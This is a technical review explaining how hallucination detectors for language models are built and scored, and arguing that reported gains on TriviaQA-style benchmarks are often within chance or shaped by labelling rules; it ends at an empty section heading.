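# Why hallucination detection research keeps producing small gains on the same few datasets

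## What is hallucination detection, and how is a detector scored?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Nothing in this procedure checks the facts, so a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination. A system built on the model can use the score to decide whether to withhold the answer, warn the user or search for evidence.

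Some detectors look the answer up in a database, but *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) points out that this works only for facts the database contains. Much of the research therefore uses no outside evidence and relies on uncertainty methods. These detectors estimate how uncertain the answering model (the model whose answers are under test) is from its probabilities, from repeated samples or from the confidence it states. *SelfCheckGPT* explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put high probability on "footballer", because its training text mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model draws is likely to be wrong.

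### Two senses of the word

In the older sense, a hallucination is output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) cite this usual definition in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and note that the term has since spread to many kinds of factual error. In the newer sense, a hallucination is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of the text the model was given.

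A sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model summarises an article about a bridge and adds the year the bridge opened, which the article leaves out. If the year is right, it is a hallucination only in the source sense. If the article gives a wrong year and the summary repeats it, the year is a hallucination only in the factual sense. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) observe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that most earlier work on hallucination used the source sense, but they chose the factual sense for their own detector.

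Research on short-answer question answering mostly uses "hallucination" in the factual sense, because it compares each answer with a reference answer. The two senses overlap when a dataset supplies a passage to read. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, gave their models the passages of the CoQA dataset, so a wrong answer there usually conflicts with the source as well. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages of a similar dataset, SQuAD, and made the models answer from memory, because recent models made too few mistakes when they could see the text.

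Farquhar and colleagues also define a narrower class, confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next. An error that the model learned from bad training data and repeats every time is not a confabulation. The standard test counts every wrong answer, so it does not separate confabulations from these learned errors.

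### The standard test

The first of the test's four steps is to ask the answering model questions from a dataset. Four datasets dominate. TriviaQA holds trivia questions, and Natural Questions (called NQ-Open in its version without source texts) holds queries that people typed into Google Search. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and SQuAD of questions about Wikipedia passages. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used all four, with between 3,610 and 9,960 questions from each. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions per dataset. They generated one answer at a low temperature, a setting that makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and treated it as the model's answer. They then generated ten more at a higher temperature for the detectors that compare samples.

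Next, the detector gives each answer a score. Some detectors produce a number between 0 and 1, while others produce an entropy or a logarithm with no fixed range. By convention, a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination, so researchers flip the sign of any score that is lower when the risk is higher.

The third step is to mark each answer right or wrong. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers use a labelling rule, an automatic procedure that compares each answer with the reference. A common choice is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, calculates what share of each text that sequence makes up, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares as the score. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital is Paris", the shared sequence is one word long, which is all of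 the reference and a quarter of the answer, so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Kuhn and colleagues counted answers scoring above 0.3 as right, so this correct answer would pass, but it would fail under the rule used by Chen, Liu and colleagues, which required a score above 0.5.

Other rules compare meaning. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran a second check with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, and required a similarity above 0.9. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. They asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no to whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors through one shared pipeline, lets the judge return a third verdict, abstention, for answers such as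 "I don't know", and leaves those answers out of the scoring. Researchers disagree about which rule to trust, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice can change how the detectors rank.

The last step compares the scores with the labels and boils the comparison down to one number, nearly always the AUROC.

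### AUROC by hand

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler way to read it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that puts every wrong answer above every right one gets 1.0. (The sentence that defines AUROC in Kuhn and colleagues has the direction reversed; their results follow the usual one.)

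Suppose a model answers five questions. The detector gives the three right answers scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs.

| | Wrong answer, score 0.5 | Wrong answer, score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, score 0.1 | in order | in order |
| Right answer, score 0.3 | in order | in order |
| Right answer, score 0.6 | out of order | in order |

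Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a user who read the scores as probabilities would now think the worst answer was fairly safe. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) state in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

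AUROC also doesn't determine which threshold to use in practice. With the five answers above, a threshold of 0.4 catches both wrong answers but also flags one right answer. A threshold of 0.7 flags no right answers but misses one of the wrong ones. The detector's AUROC is the same whichever threshold is used, and the better choice depends on how harmful a missed error is.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also measure rejection accuracy, which is closer to how a detector would be used in deployment. It is the model's accuracy on the questions that remain after it refuses to answer those with the highest scores. In the example, the model starts with three right answers out of five, or 60%. Refusing the question whose answer scored 0.9 raises its accuracy to three out of four, or 75%. Also refusing the next one, whose answer scored 0.6 and was right, lowers it to two out of three, or 67%.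 The area under the curve of these accuracies across all cut-offs is a second summary number. Unlike AUROC, it depends heavily on the answering model's initial accuracy.

### What a detector reads

Detectors differ most in how much access they need to the answering model, and researchers sort them into three levels. Black-box detectors use only the model's text, which is all that some commercial services return. Grey-box detectors also use token probabilities. White-box detectors use activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute as they process text, so they require a model whose weights the researcher can run. Manakul and colleagues already used these terms in 2023, and Li and colleagues organise their benchmark around them. The table shows the access level of each main method, how many answers it needs per question and whether it learns from labelled examples.

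| Detector | Access | Reads | Several answers per question | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Black-box | A number the model writes | No | No |
| SelfCheckGPT | Black-box | Agreement among sampled texts | Yes | No |
| Perplexity | Grey-box | Token probabilities of one answer | No | No |
| Length-normalised entropy | Grey-box | Token probabilities of many answers | Yes | No |
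| P(True) | Grey-box | Probability of the word "True" | Optional | No, though some versions show solved examples |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | Probabilities, grouped by meaning | Yes | No |
| EigenScore | White-box | Activations of many answers | Yes | No |
| SAPLMA probe | White-box | Activations for one statement | No | Yes |

### Detectors that read only text

The simplest detection method is to prompt the model to rate its own confidence. In the version Li and colleagues use, the prompt contains the question and the model's answer, and the model is asked for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for its confidence that the answer is completely correct. The hallucination score is one minus that number.

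SelfCheckGPT samples further answers to the same prompt, 20 in the paper's experiments, and checks whether each one supports the original answer. Manakul and colleagues designed it for longer passages, so it scores each sentence separately. They tried five ways of checking. One uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Another asks a language model whether the sampled passage supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples. If the model answers "no" for 14 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other six, the sentence scores 0.7.

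### Detectors that read probabilities

Token probabilities give a cheaper signal, because a single answer is enough. The obvious measure is the probability of the whole answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It penalises length: two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, though the model was equally sure at every step. Perplexity methods remove this effect by averaging over the tokens. If an answer has *T* tokens and the model gave them the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*<sub>T</sub>, its score is

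$$-\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_T}{T}$$

Both answers now score 0.105. Strictly, this score is the logarithm of the perplexity, but it ranks the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. Length-normalised entropy is the mean of this score over several answers sampled for the same question. It measures how surprising the model's answers typically are, while perplexity measures how surprising one particular answer is.

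To compute P(True), Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from a model, showed it to the model again and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model put on "True", and one minus P(True) is the hallucination score. They also tried listing several of the model's other samples before asking about one of them. Farquhar and colleagues used that variant and added up to 20 solved examples to the prompt, each with its correct verdict, so their version uses some labelled data. They could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it the question ten times and took the share of "yes" replies. Enough repeated sampling can therefore replace a missing probability, which makes the access levels less rigid than they look.

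Semantic entropy addresses the problem that all these probabilities are assigned to wordings rather than meanings. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, comes to 0.94 over the three answers. But the first two answers mean the same thing, and merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

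The method works in three stages. It samples several answers, typically ten. It then sorts them into groups by meaning, with the rule that two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A natural language inference model or a general-purpose language model makes that judgement. Finally it computes the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

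Here *c* runs over the groups, and *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer to question *x* falls in group *c*. One can estimate this probability by summing the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues also propose a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the answers' text.

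Say that ten samples answer the question of when a bridge opened. Six say 1932 in various wordings, three say 1934 and one says 1930. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats,}$$

a nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten samples with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30. Ten samples that agree give 0, and they give 0 whether the shared answer is right or wrong. A confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high probability, thus gets the best possible score, which is the core of the case that Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make against such methods.

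The result also depends on how the method groups answers. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The entailment check put these answers in separate groups because the year does not imply the day. The method therefore flagged a confabulation, though a human reader would probably have thought the answers agreed.

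### Detectors that read activations

EigenScore applies the same idea of agreement among samples to the model's internal representations, with no grouping step. Chen, Liu and colleagues draw ten answers and, for each, record the activations of the last token in a middle layer, a vector of several thousand numbers that stands for the whole answer. They compute the covariance matrix Σ of these *K* = 10 vectors, a table of how closely each pair of answers aligns, and define

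$$\mathrm{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I)$$

with α = 0.001, a small term that keeps the logarithm finite (*I* is the identity matrix). The determinant is large when the vectors point in different directions and close to zero when they coincide. Two answers are enough to see why. Scale the vectors to length one and let *r* be their similarity. The determinant of Σ is then 1 − *r*², which is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for identical ones. With α included, the EigenScore is about 0 in the first case and about −3.1 in the second. Agreement means a low score here too, so confident errors remain a difficulty, and Chen, Liu and colleagues try to reduce it by clipping the most extreme activations during generation, which they link to overconfident answers.

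A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activation go with true statements and which with false ones. Azaria and Mitchell based their SAPLMA probe on the idea that the truth of a sentence affects what text is likely to follow it. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" might be followed by text that calls the claim an old misconception. The activations of a model that predicts text well should therefore contain some information about whether a sentence is true.

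To look for that trace, Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made many of the false ones by swapping a value in a table, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a model of about 7 billion parameters, recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer and trained a probe, a network with three small hidden layers, to output the probability that the statement was true. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about the topic. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, still uses this design. It picks the layer with the best AUROC on held-out data and uses the probe to choose among four answer options.

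Related probes predict other targets. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that it will answer correctly. They call this P(IK), for "I know". Li and colleagues include a probe that learns to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer, which removes the need to sample ten.

A probe for correctness needs to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Azaria and Mitchell knew which of their statements were true because they had constructed them. On the short-answer datasets, a labelling rule marks the answers, and usually the same rule later scores the probe. The probe can therefore learn a quirk of the rule in training and score higher on the test because of it.

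## How narrow is the testing, and how small are the gains?

Hallucination went from a niche concern to a mainstream research topic in about five years. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) searched the papers of seven natural-language-processing conferences and two journals for mentions of it. In 2019, 36 of 1,841 papers (2%) mentioned it, and in 2024, 748 of 3,055 (24.5%) did. Over the same period, the number of papers with the term in their title rose from 1 to 47.

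These counts cover all research on hallucination, not only detection, and most of the 748 papers don't mention detection in their abstracts. Two narrower sets of figures also show growth. *Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP (UncertaiNLP 2025)* (2025) reports that the event received 50 submissions, accepted 27 and had nearly doubled in size since its first edition the year before. For hallucinations in computer code, *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counted 5 papers in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 13 in the first half of 2025. Of these papers, 58% proposed new methods and 14% built benchmarks.

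### Where researchers first tested the best-known detectors

Li and colleagues list the models and datasets that the original papers used for the detectors in their benchmark. The list has 17 rows but covers only 13 papers. Two rows are versions of SelfCheckGPT. Three others (perplexity, length-normalised entropy and lexical similarity, which measures word overlap among sampled answers) repeat the settings of SAR, a later method whose paper is the reference for all four.

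The list gives CoQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions for EigenScore, but Chen, Liu and colleagues also tested it on TriviaQA. The counts below include this correction.

| Used in the original tests | Papers out of 13 |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 |
| SQuAD | 4 |
| CoQA | 3 |
| Natural Questions | 3 |
| At least one of these four | 7 |
| A model from the Llama family | 10 |

Every paper that used any of the four datasets used TriviaQA. The other six papers shared little test data. Manakul and colleagues checked biographies written by GPT-3. Azaria and Mitchell wrote their own true and false statements, which the paper on PRISM, a later probe, reused. The paper on stated confidence used mathematics, law and ethics questions. CCS, which was not designed to detect hallucinations, was tested on film reviews and news topics.

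The papers vary less in the models they test than in the datasets they use. Ten of the 13 used a Llama model or one derived from it, most often with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The other three are SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues tested on GPT-3; Kadavath and colleagues' paper, which used Anthropic's own models; and CCS, which predates Llama. Li and colleagues chose detectors that had public code or were described clearly enough to reimplement, so their list represents the methods that later papers compare against rather than a random sample of the field.

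### What the newer papers test on

A group of papers that all use TriviaQA can show what else its users now test on, though not how common the dataset is. Some have gone well beyond trivia. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on some models and tested them on others, using seven datasets that include mathematics, programming and software tool use. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) adds competition mathematics, Arabic questions, long answers and problems spread over several turns. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) covers twelve datasets, one of them in four languages.

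Other papers stay close to the older pattern. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses TriviaQA, Natural Questions, CoQA and SciQ (science questions). *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses TriviaQA, SciQ, PopQA (questions about little-known people and things) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions). *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same two plus BioASQ, a biomedical set. The dataset names are more varied than they were in 2023, but the task is still mostly to answer a short factual question with a known answer. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection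 in Large Language Models* (2025), calls this task "a standard setting" and uses it for its main experiments.

The questions are also more ambiguous than the scoring allows for. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, and cites an earlier finding that more than half of the queries in Natural Questions are. When a question has two reasonable readings, a model's samples may disagree because they answer different readings. An uncertainty method will then report a high risk even if every sample is defensible.

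The range of models tested has widened less. Kamat and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of earlier detectors, uses Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The survey uses LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range than most, with six open models and four from OpenAI. The most capable of the ten was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

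### The same dataset is not the same test

Most papers use TriviaQA with a Llama model of about 8 billion parameters, but their results aren't easy to compare because researchers also choose how many questions to draw, how to prompt the model, how to pick its answer and how to decide whether the answer is right. The table adds two more papers. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), Zhang, Gotti and colleagues asked whether phrases that are rare in the training data signal a false answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) trains probes on several kinds of uncertainty signal.

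| Paper | Questions from TriviaQA | Producing the answer | Marking it right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3,310, of which a quarter for testing | Most likely token at each step | Learned similarity score (BLEURT) above 0.5 |
| Villani and colleagues | 500 | Most likely token at each step | LLM judge (GPT-4.1-nano) |
| Kamat and colleagues | Equal numbers per class | One-line instruction, temperature zero | LLM judge |
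| Zhang and colleagues | Equal numbers right and wrong | Solved examples first, then random sampling at temperature 1.0 | Exact match, or ROUGE-L of at least 0.3 |
| *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* | 3,000 | Five solved examples first | Text match, then an entailment check |

Even papers that use the same labelling rule set different cut-offs. For ROUGE-L, *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* uses 0.7, while the older papers use 0.3 and 0.5. Papers also draw their TriviaQA questions from different portions of the dataset. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* takes its 2,000 questions from the training portion, while *The Illusion of Progress* takes 3,842 from the validation portion.

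These choices matter a lot. Yang et al. and Deng et al. both ran four older detectors on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model. The detectors' AUROCs are below.

| Detector | Yang and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| EigenScore | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Perplexity ranks first in one column and last in the other. EigenScore is barely better than guessing in one and respectable in the other. The gaps between the columns range from 0.08 to 0.17, and many papers claim an advance based on a much smaller gap. One known difference between the two set-ups is how they treat answers such as "I don't know". Deng and colleagues label them truthful, whereas a rule based on similarity to the reference answer, like Yang and colleagues', would normally mark them wrong. This may explain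 only part of the disagreement.

So researchers can't compare a new detector's score in one paper with a baseline's score in another. Each team has to rerun the baselines in its own setup, and the size of its reported gain depends on how well those baselines perform there.

### What the descendants of semantic entropy add

Several methods build on semantic entropy, including the discrete version, semantic entropy probes, kernel language entropy (KLE), and SAR. KLE replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as partly the same answer. SAR gives more weight to samples that are relevant to the others. According to Li and colleagues' list of original settings, the datasets for both SAR and the probes included TriviaQA, and the answering models included 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

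The inventors of a method usually report its gain in a set-up they chose. A comparison by someone else, on one shared set of answers, is better evidence. Villani and colleagues made one when they ran 16 existing detectors as baselines for a different detector they were promoting. They used eight datasets and ten models, with 500 answers for each dataset-model pair. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-3-8B on the four usual datasets. It also includes EigenScore, which is more a related method than a descendant, and perplexity, the simplest alternative.

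| Detector | Difference from semantic entropy | CoQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | – | 0.702 | 0.544 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Counts samples, ignores probabilities | 0.680 | 0.561 | 0.667 | 0.723 |
| KLE | Degrees of similarity, no fixed groups | 0.739 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.734 |
| EigenScore | Compares activations | 0.675 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.744 |
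| Perplexity | Reads one answer only | 0.686 | 0.574 | 0.652 | 0.727 |

The largest improvement over semantic entropy in the table is 0.041, for EigenScore on TriviaQA, but EigenScore is 0.027 worse than semantic entropy on CoQA. KLE is the only method that improves on semantic entropy on all four datasets in the table. Its average over all eight datasets is 0.675, against 0.637 for semantic entropy.

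Perplexity averages 0.660 on the same eight, above semantic entropy and close to KLE, although it needs only one answer per question and the others need several. With GPT-4o-mini, KLE improves on semantic entropy, the method it builds on, averaging 0.640 compared with 0.578, but perplexity averages 0.674.

Embedding Regression, one of the methods compared, relies on a separate model's numerical representations of text. It scored 0.863 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, far above everything in the table, but came twelfth out of thirteen on both mathematics datasets with the same model.

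### Are the gains really small?

The gains are often small for methods that compute a new statistic from the answering model's own uncertainty. The detector that Villani and colleagues propose, the Calibrated Entropy Score, takes the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token and combines the average with the maximum. Its median AUROC over the 80 pairs of model and dataset is 0.653, compared with 0.652 for both perplexity and length-normalised entropy. Villani and colleagues call the advantage "consistent but small" and argue for the method mainly because it needs little computation and has mathematical guarantees.

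Zhang and colleagues added the frequency of phrases in the training data to a classifier that already used the model's probabilities. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of a small decision tree rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points over five random seeds. On NQ-Open, the same kind of tree rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a plain threshold on the probabilities reached 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

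Reported gains are larger for trained detectors. Kamat and colleagues compute how a model's parameters would have to change to make it reply "Sure" or "Unfortunately" to a question, then train a classifier on the patterns in those changes. They report an improvement of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence-based baselines.

Yang and colleagues claim far larger gains, and their paper is the best counterexample to the idea that progress comes only in small steps. With Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, their detector, HCPD, has an average AUROC of 0.882 over four datasets. The next best detector, Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA probe, averages 0.780, semantic entropy 0.732 and EigenScore 0.518. HCPD leads SAPLMA by about 0.10 and six of the twelve baselines by more than 0.20. With Qwen-3-8B, its lead over the strongest baseline is again about 0.10.

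Unlike the uncertainty methods, HCPD is a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, that reads the question and grades the answer. It chooses criteria such as factual accuracy and consistency of dates, gives each a weight, scores the answer on each and adds up the result. In Yang and colleagues' example, the answering model says that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. The grader marks this down because the games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland. It is drawing on facts it learned in training, which perplexity and semantic entropy can't use.

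Most of the gain also comes from training. On TriviaQA, P(True) scores 0.561, while the grader with its criteria scores 0.665 before training and 0.863 after. The training target is each answer's BLEURT similarity to the reference, and BLEURT is also used to determine which test answers count as wrong. When Yang and colleagues used an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, instead of BLEURT, HCPD scored 0.804 on TriviaQA and the SAPLMA probe scored 0.800. HCPD's lead over SAPLMA fell from almost 8 points to 0.4.

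The premise of small gains therefore fits the many variations on uncertainty, where a new statistic competes with an old one that measures the same signal. A detector that adds new information, such as labelled examples or a second model's knowledge, can raise the score much more, at least under the labels it was trained on. The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. HCPD's 36-point lead over EigenScore reflects EigenScore's low score of 0.518 in that set-up more than HCPD's own performance. Deng and colleagues measured EigenScore at about 0.68 on TriviaQA with the same answering model.

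### How large a gain can luck produce?

An AUROC from a few hundred answers is an estimate. Another few hundred questions from the same dataset would give a somewhat different value. A standard formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, gives the size of that variation. For a true AUROC of *A*, with *n*<sub>w</sub> wrong and *n*<sub>r</sub> right answers, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_r - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_w\, n_r}}$$

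where

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

*Q*₁ approximates the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers both score higher than one right answer, and *Q*₂ the chance that one wrong answer scores higher than two right ones.

Farquhar and colleagues used 400 answers per dataset. If half of 400 answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.80, then *Q*₁ is 0.667 and *Q*₂ is 0.711. The numerator is then 19.6 and the denominator is 40,000, so the standard error is about 0.022 and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.76 to 0.84.

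A comparison of two detectors is a little more precise than this suggests, because both score the same answers. An unusually easy batch of questions helps both. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of their difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Assuming *r* = 0.6, though it will vary from pair to pair, the standard error of the difference is 0.020. A difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so any gain below about 0.04 on such a test could be chance.

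Choosing the best of several variants makes chance gains larger. Developing a detector involves many decisions, such as which layer to read, how many samples to draw, and how to combine the numbers. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions, none of them truly better than the baseline, and reports the one that scores highest. Under the same assumptions, the part of the error that the versions don't share has a standard deviation of 0.022 × √0.4, or 0.014. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will beat the baseline by about 0.02 on average by chance.

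More answers help, but slowly, since the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

| Answers tested, half of them wrong | Standard error of one AUROC | Largest difference that chance can easily explain | Average lead of the best of ten equal variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 4,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The test size in the first row is used in practice. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* draws 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and evaluates its probes on a fifth of them, or 200. At the other end of the table, TriviaQA is large enough to supply 4,000 answers, but the usual NQ-Open test set has only 3,610 questions.

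The total number of answers can also mislead when few of them are wrong. Among Villani and colleagues' pairs of model and dataset, the lowest error rate is 4%, or 20 wrong answers out of 500. At that rate and an AUROC of 0.70, the formula gives a standard error of 0.067, almost three times the value for an even split. Their own estimates are similar, with standard deviations of about 0.07 for several detectors on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B. As models get better at trivia, a test of fixed size contains fewer errors, which makes it harder to tell detectors apart.

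With Llama-3-8B, KLE beats semantic entropy by 0.013 to 0.037 on the four usual datasets, and by the standard above none of those differences is distinguishable from chance. But KLE is ahead on all eight of Villani and colleagues' datasets. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of that would be one in 256. A small gain that is consistent across many datasets can be real even when no single result would establish it, which is a good reason to test on more of them.

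HCPD's TriviaQA test has about 830 answers. A 10-point lead is far too large to come from which questions happened to be chosen, but the 0.4-point lead under the LLM judge could easily be chance.

Villani and colleagues also disclosed that they compared 44 formulas for their score. On a single test of 400 answers, the best of 44 equally good formulas would beat the baseline by about 0.03 on average through luck alone. They ranked the formulas over all 80 pairs of model and dataset, which evens out most of that luck, but they had no held-out answers to confirm the choice. Many other papers report one final formula without reporting how many were tried before it.

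## Do the labels used for scoring create false gains?

A larger test set reduces gains due to chance, but it doesn't correct errors in the labels. If a labelling rule tends to mark long answers as incorrect, it will do so whether there are 200 answers or 20,000, and a detector that rates long answers as more likely to be hallucinated will look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues worked out when labelling errors bias a comparison between detectors and when they only make differences harder to see.

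### Why some labelling errors favour a detector

Let *g* be a detector's hallucination score and *h* the true label, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a randomly chosen right answer *i* and wrong answer *j*,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0)$$

Researchers don't have *h*. They have *ĥ*, the verdict of a labelling rule, so the number they report is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}} = P(g_i < g_j \mid \hat h_i = 1,\ \hat h_j = 0)$$

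Suppose first that the rule's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share marked wrong that really are wrong. The expression that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.75 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. Both scores move a fifth of the way toward 0.5, so their order stays the same. Random label errors therefore make real gains look smaller. They don't systematically create false gains, although they add to the effect of chance on a small test.

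The ranking can change when the rule's mistakes and the detector's score have the same cause. ROUGE-L, for example, can fail a right answer because of its length. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the score is 2/(*n* + 1). A right answer then fails at six or more words under the common cut-off of 0.3, and at three or more under a cut-off of 0.5.

Take six answers to questions with one-word references. Two detectors score them: one counts words, and the other measures uncertainty and ignores length.

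| Answer | Truth | ROUGE-L label | Length in words | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 12 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0.8 |

With the true labels, length orders five of the nine pairs correctly (an AUROC of 0.56) and the uncertainty score orders eight correctly (0.89). With the ROUGE-L labels, which mislabel one answer, length orders seven of eight pairs correctly (0.88) and the uncertainty score five (0.63), so a single labelling error reverses the ranking of the two methods.

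Length is a likely shared cause because so many detectors depend on it. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, doesn't fully remove the effect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that Llama-3.1-8B's longer translations had lower perplexity, although translation quality hardly varied with length. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another possible shared cause, since rare words may both raise a model's uncertainty and lower an answer's overlap with the reference.

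### How much the labels changed the results

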